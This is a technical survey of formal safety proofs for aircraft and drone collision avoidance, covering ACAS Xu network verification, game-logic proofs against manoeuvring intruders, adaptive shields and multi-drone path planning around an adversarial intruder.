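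Their results also show how sensitive the networks are to small errors. In simulations of the tail chase, the two tools' sideways positions for the ownship differed by 243 ft on average, and by about 1,100 ft in one run. Slight differences in how the tools computed the motion led the networks to choose different advisories at one step. Both versions were safe, but a proof for one would not automatically apply to the other.

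Sensor errors can have the same effect. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) compute the smallest error that can cause a collision from a given state. They use a network verifier to find the smallest error that would produce each alternative advisory, then explore the resulting paths in order of the error required. The first collision they reach is therefore the one that requires the least error, and any smaller error cannot cause a collision from that state within the chosen time limit. In the four systems they tested, including ACAS Xu, they found failures with errors below 1% of each sensor's range.

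### When the intruder turns

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into a public benchmark with eight levels of difficulty. The hardest level varies the distance, both speeds and the intruder's heading over their full ranges, and Sheikhi and Bak considered it too hard for existing tools. Their simulations had already produced collisions at that level, so no tool can prove the whole level safe. The remaining task is to find which starting states are safe.

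They also ran a million simulations for each of several intruders that hold a constant turn. If the published figures are percentages, an intruder flying straight caused about 8 collisions per million runs at the hardest level, and one turning constantly at 1.5° or 3° per second caused between 411 and 599. The turning intruders flew in circles regardless of what the ownship did, yet collided with it at least 50 times as often as the one flying straight.

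An intruder that reacts to the ownship would be even more dangerous. Sheikhi and Bak write that the system is clearly unsafe if a faster intruder turns towards the ownship at every step, but that safety is "less clear" against a slower one. At the ownship's highest speed, 1,200 ft/s, the suicidal-pedestrian equations from pursuit theory put the barrier about 54,000 ft ahead, even for an equally fast intruder that can turn instantly. The barrier is closer at lower speeds, so it always lies within the system's range. If an intruder no faster than the ownship can start outside that range and still chase it into a collision, the fault lies in the networks.

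Bak and Tran's search could look for such chases, but the number of sets of states it tracks could become unmanageable. If the intruder could choose among five turn rates each second, every step back would still be exact, but each set could have five times as many predecessors. Over 13 seconds, this alone could multiply the number of sets by more than a billion. Merging overlapping sets would make the number manageable but bring back the over-approximation that the method was designed to avoid.

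Most research on these networks addresses easier problems. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combine nnenum with Verse, a tool for scenarios with several vehicles, but program the intruder to hold its course. The ACAS Xu test in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still checks the ten open-loop properties from 2017, in 186 combinations of property and network. In a 2026 review of the field, Christensen and colleagues cite the comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues as evidence that no tool is both complete and scalable. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a newer method for closed-loop proofs, with tests that include a car following another that brakes abruptly.

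In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a much simpler controller, a small network for two aircraft that fly towards each other at equal speed and can only accelerate up or down. The intruder tries to hit the ownship, and its maximum acceleration is three quarters of the ownship's. The paper first identifies the critical states, in which the ownship can still escape the worst possible intruder, but only with the right acceleration immediately. The network is safe if it outputs the right acceleration in all of these states.

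Genin and colleagues divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical. The network passed in 21,400 of these, or about 12%. In more than 90% of the others, the solver found a specific state in which the network failed the test. A safe choice exists in a critical state, so these failures are due to the network rather than the ownship's limited acceleration, although the boundaries of the critical region were approximate and may have included some harmless choices. Random simulation would have made the network look better, because only 9.9% of the sampled encounters entered a critical cube.

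## ACAS X as a game: a proof that needs a limit on the intruder's acceleration

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) proves, for the system's vertical advisories, that a pilot can escape an intruder that climbs and dives at will, provided the intruder's vertical acceleration stays below a fixed limit. The proof identifies the advisories that leave the pilot a way out whatever the intruder does within that limit. It isn't specific to any network, so anyone can use it to check whether a given network issues only those advisories.

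An earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the intruder holds its speed and direction. Cleaveland and colleagues instead let the intruder make independent decisions, as a second player in a game. The intruder need not be hostile, since a confused pilot who climbs whenever the ownship climbs is just as dangerous. A strategy that avoids collision with the worst possible intruder also works against a confused pilot.

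### The order of choices

Cleaveland and colleagues wrote the encounter in differential game logic, a formal language for games in which players make choices and differential equations then determine the motion. Slightly simplified, their main statement is

$$P \rightarrow \Big[\big(\text{advisory};\ (a_o := *;\ ?\,|a_o|\le a_{\max})^d;\ (a_i := *;\ ?\,|a_i|\le c;\ \text{motion})^*\big)^*\Big]\ \big(|r|>r_p \,\lor\, |h|>h_p\big)$$

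It means that if the conditions $P$ hold at the start, the ownship has a strategy that prevents an NMAC at every moment of the game in square brackets. Here $r$ and $h$ are the horizontal and vertical separations, $r_p$ is 500 ft and $h_p$ is 100 ft. The semicolon means "and then", $:= *$ is a free choice of a value, the question mark introduces a rule that the choice must obey, and the star allows any number of repetitions. The ownship makes the choices marked with the superscript $d$, and its opponent makes all the others.

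Each round has four steps:

1. The opponent picks an advisory from those that are safe in the current state.
2. The ownship's pilot picks a vertical acceleration $a_o$ of at most $a_{\max}$, knowing the advisory but not what the intruder will do.
3. The intruder picks a vertical acceleration $a_i$ of at most $c$.
4. The aircraft move for as long as the opponent likes. Steps 3 and 4 can repeat before the pilot gets another turn.

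Letting the opponent pick the advisory makes the theorem stronger, because it then holds for every safe advisory. The pilot has to choose before the intruder because ACAS X tracks the positions and velocities of other aircraft but not their accelerations.

The motion obeys

$$\dot r = -r_v, \qquad \dot h = -v, \qquad \dot v = a_o - a_i$$

where $r_v$ is the closing speed, $h$ the intruder's height above the ownship and $v$ the ownship's climb rate relative to the intruder.

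### Safe regions

Verifying the ACAS X score table directly would require checking at least half a trillion cases. Cleaveland and colleagues instead describe the states in which an advisory is safe with a formula called the safe region.

For a climb advisory, the formula follows the slowest response that still counts as obeying. The pilot accelerates upward at $a_{lo}$ until the relative climb rate reaches a target $v_{lo}$, then holds that rate. ACAS X assumes that $a_{lo}$ is a quarter of gravity ($g/4$) for an initial advisory and $g/3$ for a strengthened one. If the ownship starts below the target rate, its height gain after $t$ seconds is

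$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac12 a_{lo}t^2 & \text{until } t = (v_{lo}-v)/a_{lo} \\[4pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if, at every future time, either $|r - r_v t| > r_p$ or $h_n(t) - h > h_p$. We only need to check the slowest response, $h_n(t)$, because a pilot who climbs harder will be higher.

In one example, a level intruder approaches head-on at the ownship's altitude, with a closing speed of 400 ft/s. ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The ownship reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 ft, and is 100 ft above the intruder after 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder is more than about 2,700 ft away. The pilot in the model responds at once, and a slower pilot would need more distance.

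### From one advisory to several

In the simplest models, a single advisory must remain safe forever. Allowing the intruder to accelerate vertically leaves the safe region unchanged, because the formula already uses relative height and relative climb rate. The pilot, however, has to work harder. The winning strategy is to accelerate at $a_{lo} + c$ until the relative climb rate reaches its target, and at $c$ from then on. Whatever the intruder does, the relative climb rate then rises by at least $a_{lo}$ every second and never falls back below the target. The ownship can do this only if

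$$a_{\max} \ge a_{lo} + c$$

Against an intruder that can accelerate at $g/8$, a pilot who must gain on it at $g/4$ therefore needs an aircraft capable of $3g/8$.

Another model lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum, by changing speed or turning aside. The ownship must be 100 ft clear by the earliest moment the intruder could arrive, and stay clear afterwards in case the intruder arrives later. This intruder does not change its climb rate, and it cannot turn around and chase the ownship. No model lets the intruder manoeuvre both horizontally and vertically.

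If every advisory had to be safe forever, ACAS X would have to give strong commands early and often, and pilots might start to ignore them. The system can instead begin with a mild advisory such as "do not descend" and strengthen or reverse it later. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore also cover advisories that are only safeable, meaning that the ownship relies on a later advisory to stay safe.

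Proving that an advisory is safeable requires bounds on how high the ownship could be after $\epsilon$ seconds as well as how low, because a reversal is hardest from the highest position. The proof therefore also assumes an upper limit $a_{up}$, usually $g/2$, on the relative acceleration. The bounded-time models guarantee safety only for those $\epsilon$ seconds. If no safe advisory exists at the end, the game stops and the theorem holds trivially. The multi-advisory models avoid this by counting a state as safe only if a follow-up advisory exists.

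When the intruder manoeuvres, the pilot must accelerate at no less than $a_{lo} + c$ and no more than $a_{up} - c$ to keep the relative acceleration within both limits. The final theorem therefore has a second condition:

$$a_{up} > a_{lo} + 2c$$

With the usual values of $g/4$ and $g/2$, $c$ must be less than $g/8$. The decision process behind VerticalCAS allows the intruder an acceleration of exactly $g/8$, so with these values the theorem narrowly fails to cover that process.

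| How long an advisory must work | Intruder | Limits assumed | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | Holds its velocity | – | 18 s |
| Forever | Accelerates vertically | $a_{\max} \ge a_{lo}+c$ | 35 s |
| Forever | Varies the closing speed | Closing speed between 0 and a maximum | 35 s |
| $\epsilon$ seconds | Holds its velocity | – | 112 s |
| $\epsilon$ seconds | Accelerates vertically | $a_{lo}+c \le a_o \le a_{up}-c$ while catching up with the advisory | 319 s |
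| $\epsilon$ seconds, then a follow-up forever | Holds its velocity | – | 1,786 s |
| $\epsilon$ seconds, then a follow-up forever | Accelerates vertically | $a_{\max} \ge a_{lo}+c$ and $a_{up} > a_{lo}+2c$ | 1,404 s |

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checked all seven proofs, with Mathematica handling the arithmetic.

The theorems guarantee that a pilot with a safe advisory can escape, but they don't guarantee that every pilot who obeys the advisory will do so. An ACAS X advisory specifies an absolute climb rate, whereas the winning strategy maintains a climb rate relative to the intruder. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft/min obeys by reaching that rate and holding it. If the intruder then starts climbing too, the pilot is no longer following the winning strategy.

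The final model also assumes that the pilot changes acceleration exactly when the relative climb rate is about to leave the advised range. If the system updates once a second, an intruder accelerating at $g/8$ can push the rate 4 ft/s outside that range before the pilot can react.

### Why the intruder needs a limit

Cleaveland and colleagues would have liked to prove that the ownship can evade any aircraft, but write that this is "just not possible if the intruder aircraft is strictly more maneuverable". They say their results apply to any intruder less manoeuvrable than the ownship. Their conditions also exclude an equally manoeuvrable intruder, because $a_{lo}$ is positive and $a_{\max}$ must be at least $a_{lo} + c$.

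A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows what happens as the intruder's limit approaches the ownship's. Suppose the aircraft are at the same altitude with the same climb rate. The ownship accelerates upward at $a_o$, and the intruder follows at $c$. The time the ownship needs to gain 100 ft is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h_p}{a_o - c}}$$

For an ownship that accelerates at $g/4$, this gives the following times.

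| Intruder's vertical acceleration | Time to gain 100 ft |
|---|---|
| None | 5 s |
| $g/8$ | 7 s |
| $3g/16$ | 10 s |
| $g/4$ | Never |

An intruder as capable as the ownship can copy its acceleration, since the order of choices allows this. The relative climb rate then stays at zero, and the aircraft meet at the same altitude however early the ownship began to climb. An intruder that can accelerate harder than the ownship can also close an existing altitude gap. If the intruder accelerates at $g/3$ and the ownship at $g/4$, reducing the gap from 1,000 ft to 100 ft takes 26 seconds.

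In the horizontal plane, an equally capable ownship that starts far enough away can stop the intruder from closing in. Climbing does not change the horizontal closing speed, so the aircraft still meet horizontally at the same time. With equal vertical limits and no turning, the intruder can force an NMAC from every state that would lead to one if neither aircraft accelerated, however far apart they start.

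The ownship can also copy the intruder. If the aircraft are already on course to pass more than 100 ft apart vertically, matching the intruder's acceleration preserves that separation.

Real aircraft also have a maximum climb rate, which makes an advantage in acceleration temporary. If both aircraft start level and have the same maximum climb rate $V$, the ownship stops gaining height once the intruder reaches $V$ as well. By then its total gain is

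$$\frac{V^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{c} - \frac{1}{a_o}\right)$$

If the ownship accelerates at $g/4$, the intruder accelerates at $g/8$, and both can climb at up to 1,500 ft/min, the ownship gains at most 39 ft of separation, so it never gets 100 ft clear. With a maximum of 2,500 ft/min, it can gain 108 ft and passes 100 ft after 8.4 seconds. If the ownship has the higher maximum climb rate, it can eventually pull away even from an intruder with the same acceleration.

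Cleaveland and colleagues' models limit acceleration and relative climb rate but not absolute climb rate. If an intruder in level flight accelerated upward at $g/8$ for 30 seconds, an ownship climbing 1,500 ft/min faster than the intruder would reach more than 8,000 ft/min, over three times the strongest climb that ACAS X commands. The inequality $a_{\max} \ge a_{lo} + c$ therefore guarantees an escape only while the ownship can still climb faster.

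### Checking a network against the safe region

A network inherits a proof of this kind only if its advisories always stay within the safe region. VerSAILLE, the grid-free method of Teuber and colleagues, checks this with two formulas that it extracts from the proved model. The invariant $\zeta_s$ describes the states in which the guarantee holds, and the monitor $\zeta_c$ describes the commands that the model permits in each state. A solver then looks for an input that satisfies

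$$\zeta_s \land \neg\zeta_c$$

Such an input is a state that the guarantee covers and in which the network gives a forbidden command. If no such input exists, the network is safe for unlimited time, because the system starts inside the invariant and every permitted command keeps it there. The solver does not have to simulate the motion, because the original proof already covers it.

The formulas for aircraft contain squares and products of variables, which most network verifiers cannot handle. They also combine many conditions with "and" and "or", so one formula could split into 39 trillion simple cases. Teuber and colleagues' algorithm, Mosaic, needs about 19,000 queries for the same formula. It replaces the curved boundaries with straight pieces, then checks every apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

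They tested eight VerticalCAS networks, one for each previous advisory, against an intruder in level flight. The tests covered height differences of up to 8,000 ft and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the horizontal encounter, but not "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The network for "do not climb" passed only because the exact check ruled out false counterexamples that the approximation had produced. The other six failed, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions.

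In one counterexample, the network switches the ownship's advisory from a climb at 1,500 ft/min to a descent at 1,500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The check covers only states in which the previous advisory is still safe, so in every counterexample the network could have avoided the NMAC by repeating that advisory. However, a counterexample does not prove that the network's advisories would ever lead the aircraft into that state.

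Teuber and colleagues used Jeannin and colleagues' older safe region, which assumes that the intruder does not manoeuvre. They also ran a partial search with climbing or descending intruders, and found counterexamples for the two remaining networks as well. An intruder that is free to accelerate may choose not to, and Cleaveland and colleagues' single-advisory model uses the same safe region for both kinds of intruder. All eight networks would therefore fail a check based on that model.

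Teuber and colleagues did test one network against an adversary, in a problem where a Zeppelin must avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. They converted an existing game proof, in which the wind is the opponent, into an ordinary safety proof and trained a network in random turbulence. The network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. These commands were dangerous only after particular sequences of gusts, which random turbulence hardly ever produces.

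*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same theorem prover to a neural network that controls a car.

### When the limit is unknown

The ownship's pilot cannot see the intruder's acceleration limit $c$. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer the limit from the type of aircraft, which is easier for an airliner than for an unidentified drone. In some of their models, the ownship uses an estimate of $c$ and revises that estimate if the intruder exceeds it. But the strategy they prove to be winning uses the true worst case from the start, since a revision may come too late.

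Watching the intruder gives only a lower bound on its acceleration limit, but the proof needs an upper bound. An intruder that has accelerated at $g/10$ can accelerate at least that hard, and it may be capable of much more.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. A shield is a program that checks each command from an untrusted controller and replaces any that it cannot show to be safe. An ordinary shield must use worst-case assumptions for everything unknown, so it intervenes often. An adaptive shield starts with the same assumptions and relaxes them as measurements come in.

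Each relaxation carries a small risk of error, which the shield deducts from a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. Once the budget runs out, the shield accepts no more conclusions that carry a risk. Feng and colleagues prove that the system then stays safe forever with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, provided the real environment matches the model. To prevent cherry-picking, the program that allocates the budget has no access to the measured values.

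For example, the shield can bound the intruder's present climb rate from readings $\omega_i$ taken at times $t_i$. If the measurement noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, an upper bound that fails with probability at most $\varepsilon'$ is

$$\bar v = \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\omega_i + A\,|t-t_i|\big) + z\,\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, $A$ is the intruder's acceleration limit, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon'$. Averaging more readings reduces the noise, but the intruder may have changed its climb rate since the older ones were taken.

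In Feng and colleagues' aircraft example, $\sigma$ is 2 m/s and $A$ is 3 m/s². For an error probability of 10⁻⁸, the latest reading alone gives a bound 11.2 m/s above the measured rate. Averaging the last two readings, taken a second apart, reduces this margin to 9.4 m/s. Averaging the last ten increases it to 17 m/s because the older readings are out of date. Readings go out of date sooner when the intruder is more agile.

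This calculation needs $A$, so the shield must still be given the intruder's acceleration limit, but it infers whether the intruder is compliant. A compliant intruder that starts below the ownship never accelerates upward, and one that starts above never accelerates downward. The shield treats any other intruder as an adversary.

The aircraft meet after 40 seconds and must then be at least 200 m apart vertically. Both can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², a case that Cleaveland and colleagues' inequalities exclude. The ownship can escape because the model keeps the intruder within 2,000 m of the ownship's starting altitude but doesn't limit the ownship's own altitude. At full acceleration, the ownship gains 2,400 m in 40 seconds and passes above any altitude the intruder can reach. By then it is climbing at 120 m/s, or nearly 24,000 ft/min, so the guarantee depends on an unrealistic climb rate.

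The shield receives two signs of compliance, one from a radio call and one from the intruder's trajectory. If the intruder is non-compliant, each sign wrongly indicates compliance with probability 10⁻⁴, so relying on one alone would exceed the budget of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. If the two errors are independent, both signs are wrong with probability 10⁻⁸, which is within the budget.

The experiments compared a learned controller without a shield, with an ordinary shield and with an adaptive one. Without a shield, the controller crashed an average of 25 times in 250 test encounters. With either shield, it never crashed in training or testing. Scores were higher when the ownship stayed closer to its planned altitude, and averaged 6.6 with the adaptive shield and 4.5 with the ordinary one. However, each simulated intruder picked one acceleration at random and kept it throughout the encounter, so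 the absence of crashes is little evidence of how the shields would perform against an intruder that reacts.

### An intruder that pretends to comply

A hostile intruder can answer the radio call correctly and fly like a compliant aircraft until the shield has classified it as one. The radio reply and the flight path are then both misleading for the same reason, and the probability of error rises from 10⁻⁸ to nearly 1. Feng and colleagues' theorem does not apply here, because it assumes independent errors with known rates. If more than one intruder in ten million used this trick successfully, collisions would exceed the budget even if the shield made no other errors.

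The second sign arrives ten seconds into the encounter, so the intruder has 30 seconds left. Even with the model's 50 m/s limit on its climb rate, it can climb more than 1,000 m from level flight in that time, which is more than five times the required separation of 200 m.

The shield would not correct its error when the intruder began to accelerate, because it only replaces a bound with a tighter one. This rule is part of the safety proof, since new information must never turn a state the shield had classified as safe into an unsafe one. The learned controller might still react to the intruder's climb, but the shield would not force it to.

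A shield that may face hostile intruders therefore cannot rely on signs of compliance, because the intruder controls them. It can still combine the ownship's measurements of the intruder's position and climb rate with a known acceleration limit. Feng and colleagues did not test this combination. Their ordinary shield used neither kind of information, so its score of 4.5 probably overstates how much ignoring compliance worsens performance.

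## One hostile intruder among many planned flights

The proofs so far assume that the ownship has only the intruder to avoid. A delivery drone over a city shares the air with many others, and a turn to avoid an intruder may take it into a neighbour's path, forcing the neighbour to swerve too. *Robust Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Adversarial Intruder* (Chen, Bansal and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to plan flights that rules out this chain reaction, even if the intruder is hostile and flies as well as the planned drones. The guarantee holds only if the intruder leaves within a strict time limit.

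### Planning in order of priority

Solving one Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for fifty drones together is infeasible, because three variables per drone make 150 variables, far more than such a computation can handle. Chen, Fisac and colleagues (2014), in *Safe Sequential Path Planning of Multi-Vehicle Systems*, avoid the joint computation by ranking the drones. The first drone plans as if it were alone, the second treats the first as a moving obstacle, the third avoids both, and so on. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of drones.

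Each plan comes from a backward reachable set. The computation starts from the drone's destination at its scheduled arrival time and works backward in time, leaving out every state that would conflict with a higher-priority drone. The drone's latest departure time is when the set reaches its starting point. If a drone's path is blocked, it can always leave earlier.

Wind prevents a drone from following its path exactly, so lower-priority drones must avoid every place it might be. *Safe Sequential Path Planning Under Disturbances and Imperfect Information* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2016) offers three ways to compute those places, depending on whether the lower-priority drones have the exact control rule of the drones ahead of them, only the information that those drones will arrive on time, or the path that each has committed to track. In a four-vehicle example from Chen and colleagues,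 the lowest-priority vehicle had to leave 2.04 time units before its arrival when it had the others' control rules, and 3.39 when it had only the information that they would arrive on time.

To guarantee that a drone can track its path, the planner uses only part of the drone's speed and turn rate and reserves the rest for correcting for wind. The worst tracking error comes from a pursuit game in which the drone chases an imaginary point on the path, with the point's motion and the wind both chosen to increase the distance between them. Bansal, Chen and colleagues, in *Provably Safe and Scalable Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, give this error as 5 m in winds up to 6 m/s and 35 m in winds up to 11 m/s.

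### When a drone must react

The intruder may be an attacker or a stray that knows nothing about the plans. Nobody has to predict when it will appear, where it will come from or how it will steer. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Only one intruder affects the drones at a time.
- Someone removes it within a time $T$ of its first affecting them, for example by forcing it out of their altitude layer.
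- The planners know its dynamics, or use a model that overstates its abilities.
- When it first appears, it is not yet close enough to force a collision with any drone within $T$.

The last assumption concerns the forced-collision set with a deadline. In relative coordinates, this is

$$F_T = \{x_0 : \exists\, \sigma\ \forall\, u(\cdot)\ \exists\, t \le T\ \text{ such that } x(t) \text{ is a collision}\}$$

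with the wind always on the intruder's side. A drone can ignore the intruder while it is outside this set. When the intruder reaches the edge, the drone drops its plan and makes the best escape manoeuvre until the intruder has gone.

An escaping drone could go anywhere, so the plans keep every pair of drones far enough apart that no manoeuvres by either could make them collide within $T$. They also keep each drone far enough from buildings that it couldn't hit one within $T$. A drone can therefore avoid the intruder without checking whether its escape route is free, which stops the chain reaction.

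Afterwards the affected drones need new plans, and in the 2016 method a single intruder could disrupt all of them. Bansal, Chen and Tomlin (2017), in *Safe and Resilient Multi-vehicle Trajectory Planning Under Adversarial Intruder*, let the planner choose the largest number $k$ of drones that an intruder can disturb. They do it by making the intruder spend at least $T/k$ travelling from the edge of one drone's forced-collision set to the edge of the next. For this, the intruder must start outside the next drone's buffer:

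$$B = \{x_0 : \exists\, u(\cdot)\ \exists\, d(\cdot)\ \exists\, t \le T/k\ \text{ such that } x(t) \in F_{T-T/k}\}$$

The buffer's definition uses "exists" for the drone's steering $u$, where the forced-collision set uses "for all", so the buffer accounts for a drone that flies toward the intruder. The proof needs this pessimistic assumption because a drone that has not yet had to react is still following its plan, which may lead toward the intruder.

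### Fifty drones over San Francisco

Bansal, Chen and Tomlin simulated fifty drones flying from one starting point to four destinations in a 5 km by 5 km area of San Francisco, with tall buildings as obstacles. The drones and the intruder can fly at up to 25 m/s, stop in the air and turn at up to 2 radians (115°) per second. The wind reaches 6 m/s. The intruder stays for at most 10 seconds and may disturb at most three drones.

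With these numbers, the intruder needs at least 3.33 seconds to get from one drone to the next. A drone and an intruder flying towards each other, each with a tailwind, close at 62 m/s, so the gap between two drones' forced-collision sets must be up to 207 m wide. This figure would be 310 m for a limit of two drones and 155 m for a limit of four.

In a smaller run, the drones flew towards the intruder, which forced the first three to react after 0, 3.33 and 6.67 seconds and reached the fourth just as time ran out. When the drones followed their plans instead, the intruder reached the second only after 6.4 seconds and did not reach the third.

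Bansal and colleagues state that a drone must be able to detect the intruder from 100 m away. But they also give 100 m as the collision distance, so a drone with that sensor would detect the intruder only at the moment of collision. Their model implies a range of at least 220 m, because the wind can push the intruder forward at 6 m/s while holding the drone back at 6 m/s. The intruder then gains 12 m/s even on a drone that flees at full speed, which over 10 seconds adds 120 m to the collision distance. In still air, the drone could stop, turn on the spot and fly away, and the intruder would gain less than 30 m, so a range of 130 m would be enough. A steady wind carries both aircraft along equally, so the range needed in one is closer to 130 m than to 220 m.

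The main drawback is the amount of airspace required. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the drones fly far apart but do not measure the loss of capacity or the delay. The journal version's formulas allow an estimate. Two escaping drones can approach each other at 62 m/s for 10 seconds, so they must start about 720 m apart to stay outside the 100 m collision distance. Without an intruder, they need only 110 m, which is the collision distance plus 5 m of tracking error for each drone. Planning for an intruder therefore reduces the number of drones the same area can hold to about a fortieth. On a shared route at the planned speed of about 12 m/s, one drone would pass every minute instead of every nine seconds.

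In Chen and colleagues' five-vehicle simulation, this spread out four planned flights that had the same scheduled arrival time. When the intruder left, the lowest-priority vehicle had nearly reached its destination and the highest-priority one had not taken off.

### The time it takes to replan

Once the intruder has gone, each disturbed drone becomes the lowest in priority and gets a new plan and arrival time. Replanning took 15 minutes per drone on an ordinary processor. On two graphics processors, it took 9 seconds per drone, or 27 seconds for three drones.

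The safety proof assumes the new plans are ready the moment the intruder leaves, so it does not cover the 27 seconds that replanning takes. The spacing protects the drones only for the 10 seconds before the intruder leaves, and a drone that hovers while it waits may be in the way of another whose plan has not changed. Bansal and colleagues expect more computing power to cut replanning to a fraction of a second. The planner could instead count the wait as part of the intruder's stay, but planning for 37 seconds rather than 10 would increase the spacing from 720 m to about 2.4 km.

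### Removing the assumptions one at a time

In still air, an intruder that stays longer than 10 seconds cannot catch a drone that is already flying directly away at the same speed. But the drone may hit a neighbouring drone or a building, because the planner reserved only enough space for 10 seconds. This is a planning failure, and the remedy is to reserve more space. A 60-second stay would require about 3.8 km between drones, in an area 5 km across.

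In the wind that the model allows, the intruder can keep closing on the drone at 12 m/s, so the forced-collision set grows for as long as the intruder stays. For a 60-second stay, the drone would have to detect it from at least 820 m away. With no time limit, the intruder could force a collision from any distance, even though its own speed and turn rate are no better than the drone's. The guarantee therefore holds against an equally capable intruder in this wind only because the intruder's stay is limited.

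Suppose a drone in still air is flying between two intruders, with one 130 m away on each side. It could escape from either alone by turning away, but here that would take it towards the other. If it flies straight on, both come within 100 m in about 1.5 seconds. Rearranging the other drones' plans would not help, so this failure is physical. The planner would need a larger forced-collision set, computed for both intruders together, and the drones would need longer-range sensors to match.

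Two intruders far apart cause a planning failure instead. Each can disturb three drones, so six may need new plans. If the second intruder arrives a few seconds after the first, drones avoiding different intruders may also be off their plans for longer than the 10 seconds their spacing allows for. Bansal and colleagues suggest dividing a large airspace into regions small enough that two intruders in one region are unlikely, and leave simultaneous intruders to future work.

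The papers allow for several intruders one after another, but this works only if replanning has restored the buffers before the next intruder arrives. An escape can leave two drones barely more than the collision distance apart, and the papers do not show how long the drones then need to regain their spacing.

Given unlimited time, a faster intruder with enough agility can catch a drone from any starting position, but in 10 seconds an intruder flying at 35 m/s covers only 100 m more than it would at 25 m/s. If the higher speed is known during planning, a longer detection range and wider spacing restore the guarantee.

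If the planner does not know that the intruder is faster, a drone that waits until the intruder reaches the edge of the old forced-collision set may already be unable to escape. This is a physical failure, though a better model of the intruder would have prevented it. The limit on disturbed drones also fails, because the intruder can now cross a 207 m gap in 2.9 seconds instead of 3.33 and so reach a fourth drone after 8.6 seconds. That drone can still escape if it reacts early enough, but the operator must compute a fourth plan.

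An intruder might first appear at close range, already inside the forced-collision set, where no steering by the drone can guarantee its safety. This could happen if the intruder takes off from a roof below the drone or if the drone's sensors miss it until it is that close. Planning can help only beforehand, by keeping drones away from places where an intruder could appear without warning.

### If a network did the steering

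These systems compute the sets and the best controls before the flight and store them in tables, where the drone looks up its command. Nothing is learned, but the results still depend on numerical accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' graphics-processor software approximates one of the terms that keep the calculation stable, and their evidence that this is harmless comes from simulations, where it worked well.

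A network could replace the tables, as it did for ACAS Xu. The spacing already allows for every manoeuvre the drone can make in 10 seconds, so there would be no need to prove that the network avoids buildings and neighbours during an escape. Two other properties would still need proof.

The first is that the network keeps its drone within the promised tracking error in any permitted wind. If the drone strayed 20 m from its path instead of 5 m, the other drones would be avoiding the wrong region.

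The second is that it escapes from the intruder. The planner relies on the drone being safe whenever the intruder starts outside $F_T$. The best possible controller guarantees this, but a network may fail to escape from some of those states. The planner would then have to replace $F_T$ with the network's controller-unsafe set for the same 10 seconds or, since that set is hard to compute exactly, with the flagged set from a verifier. Both contain $F_T$, so the guarantee would still hold, but the drones would need longer-range sensors and more space between them.

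The short deadline would make such a proof easier than the one that failed for HorizontalCAS. Even if the verifier's errors let the computed intruder move an extra grid cell every second, the error would total only ten cells after 10 seconds, or 50 m if the cells are 5 m wide. A planner can add that distance to the spacing.

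## Controllers trained against an adversary

The HorizontalCAS networks learned from a score table computed for an intruder that turns at random. Training a controller against an intruder that tries to cause a collision makes the controller much harder to beat, but it does not restore the guarantee, because a proof has to cover every intruder within the bound and training produces only a few of them.

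In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), two pursuers chase a learned evader around a closed square field with a round obstacle in the middle. The evader escaped in all 50 trials against pursuers that each planned their own moves with a standard method. A pair that had learned to cooperate caught it 42% of the time. After the first 50 trials, an engineer could have stated with 95% confidence that the failure rate against those pursuers was below 6%, but that bound would have been far too low for the cooperating pair.

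### Learning the value of the game

An exact solution of the pursuit game gives both the forced-collision set and the best escape from every state outside it. Grid methods can compute this solution for up to five or six variables. That is enough for two aircraft, even if both can change speed, since a worked example by the CMU Intent Lab models that case with five variables. Adding a third aircraft requires more variables than grid methods can handle.

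Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network $\phi_\theta(x,t)$. Its output estimates the closest approach that the intruder can force in the time remaining, minus the collision distance $r$. The network needs no correct answers to copy, because the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation supplies the test. At randomly chosen states and times, training reduces the loss

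$$\big|\phi_\theta(x,0)-\ell(x)\big| \;+\; \lambda\,\Big|\min\Big\{\tfrac{\partial \phi_\theta}{\partial t}+H(x,\nabla\phi_\theta),\ \ \ell(x)-\phi_\theta(x,t)\Big\}\Big|$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the present distance minus $r$, which is the correct value when no time is left. The term weighted by $\lambda$ measures how far the network departs from the equation at earlier times. Training begins at $t=0$ alone and gradually extends the time window backwards, so each stage builds on values the network has already learned.

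The loss depends on the network's slopes as well as its values, so Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions. ReLU networks, whose slopes are constant over whole regions, had errors about ten times as large.

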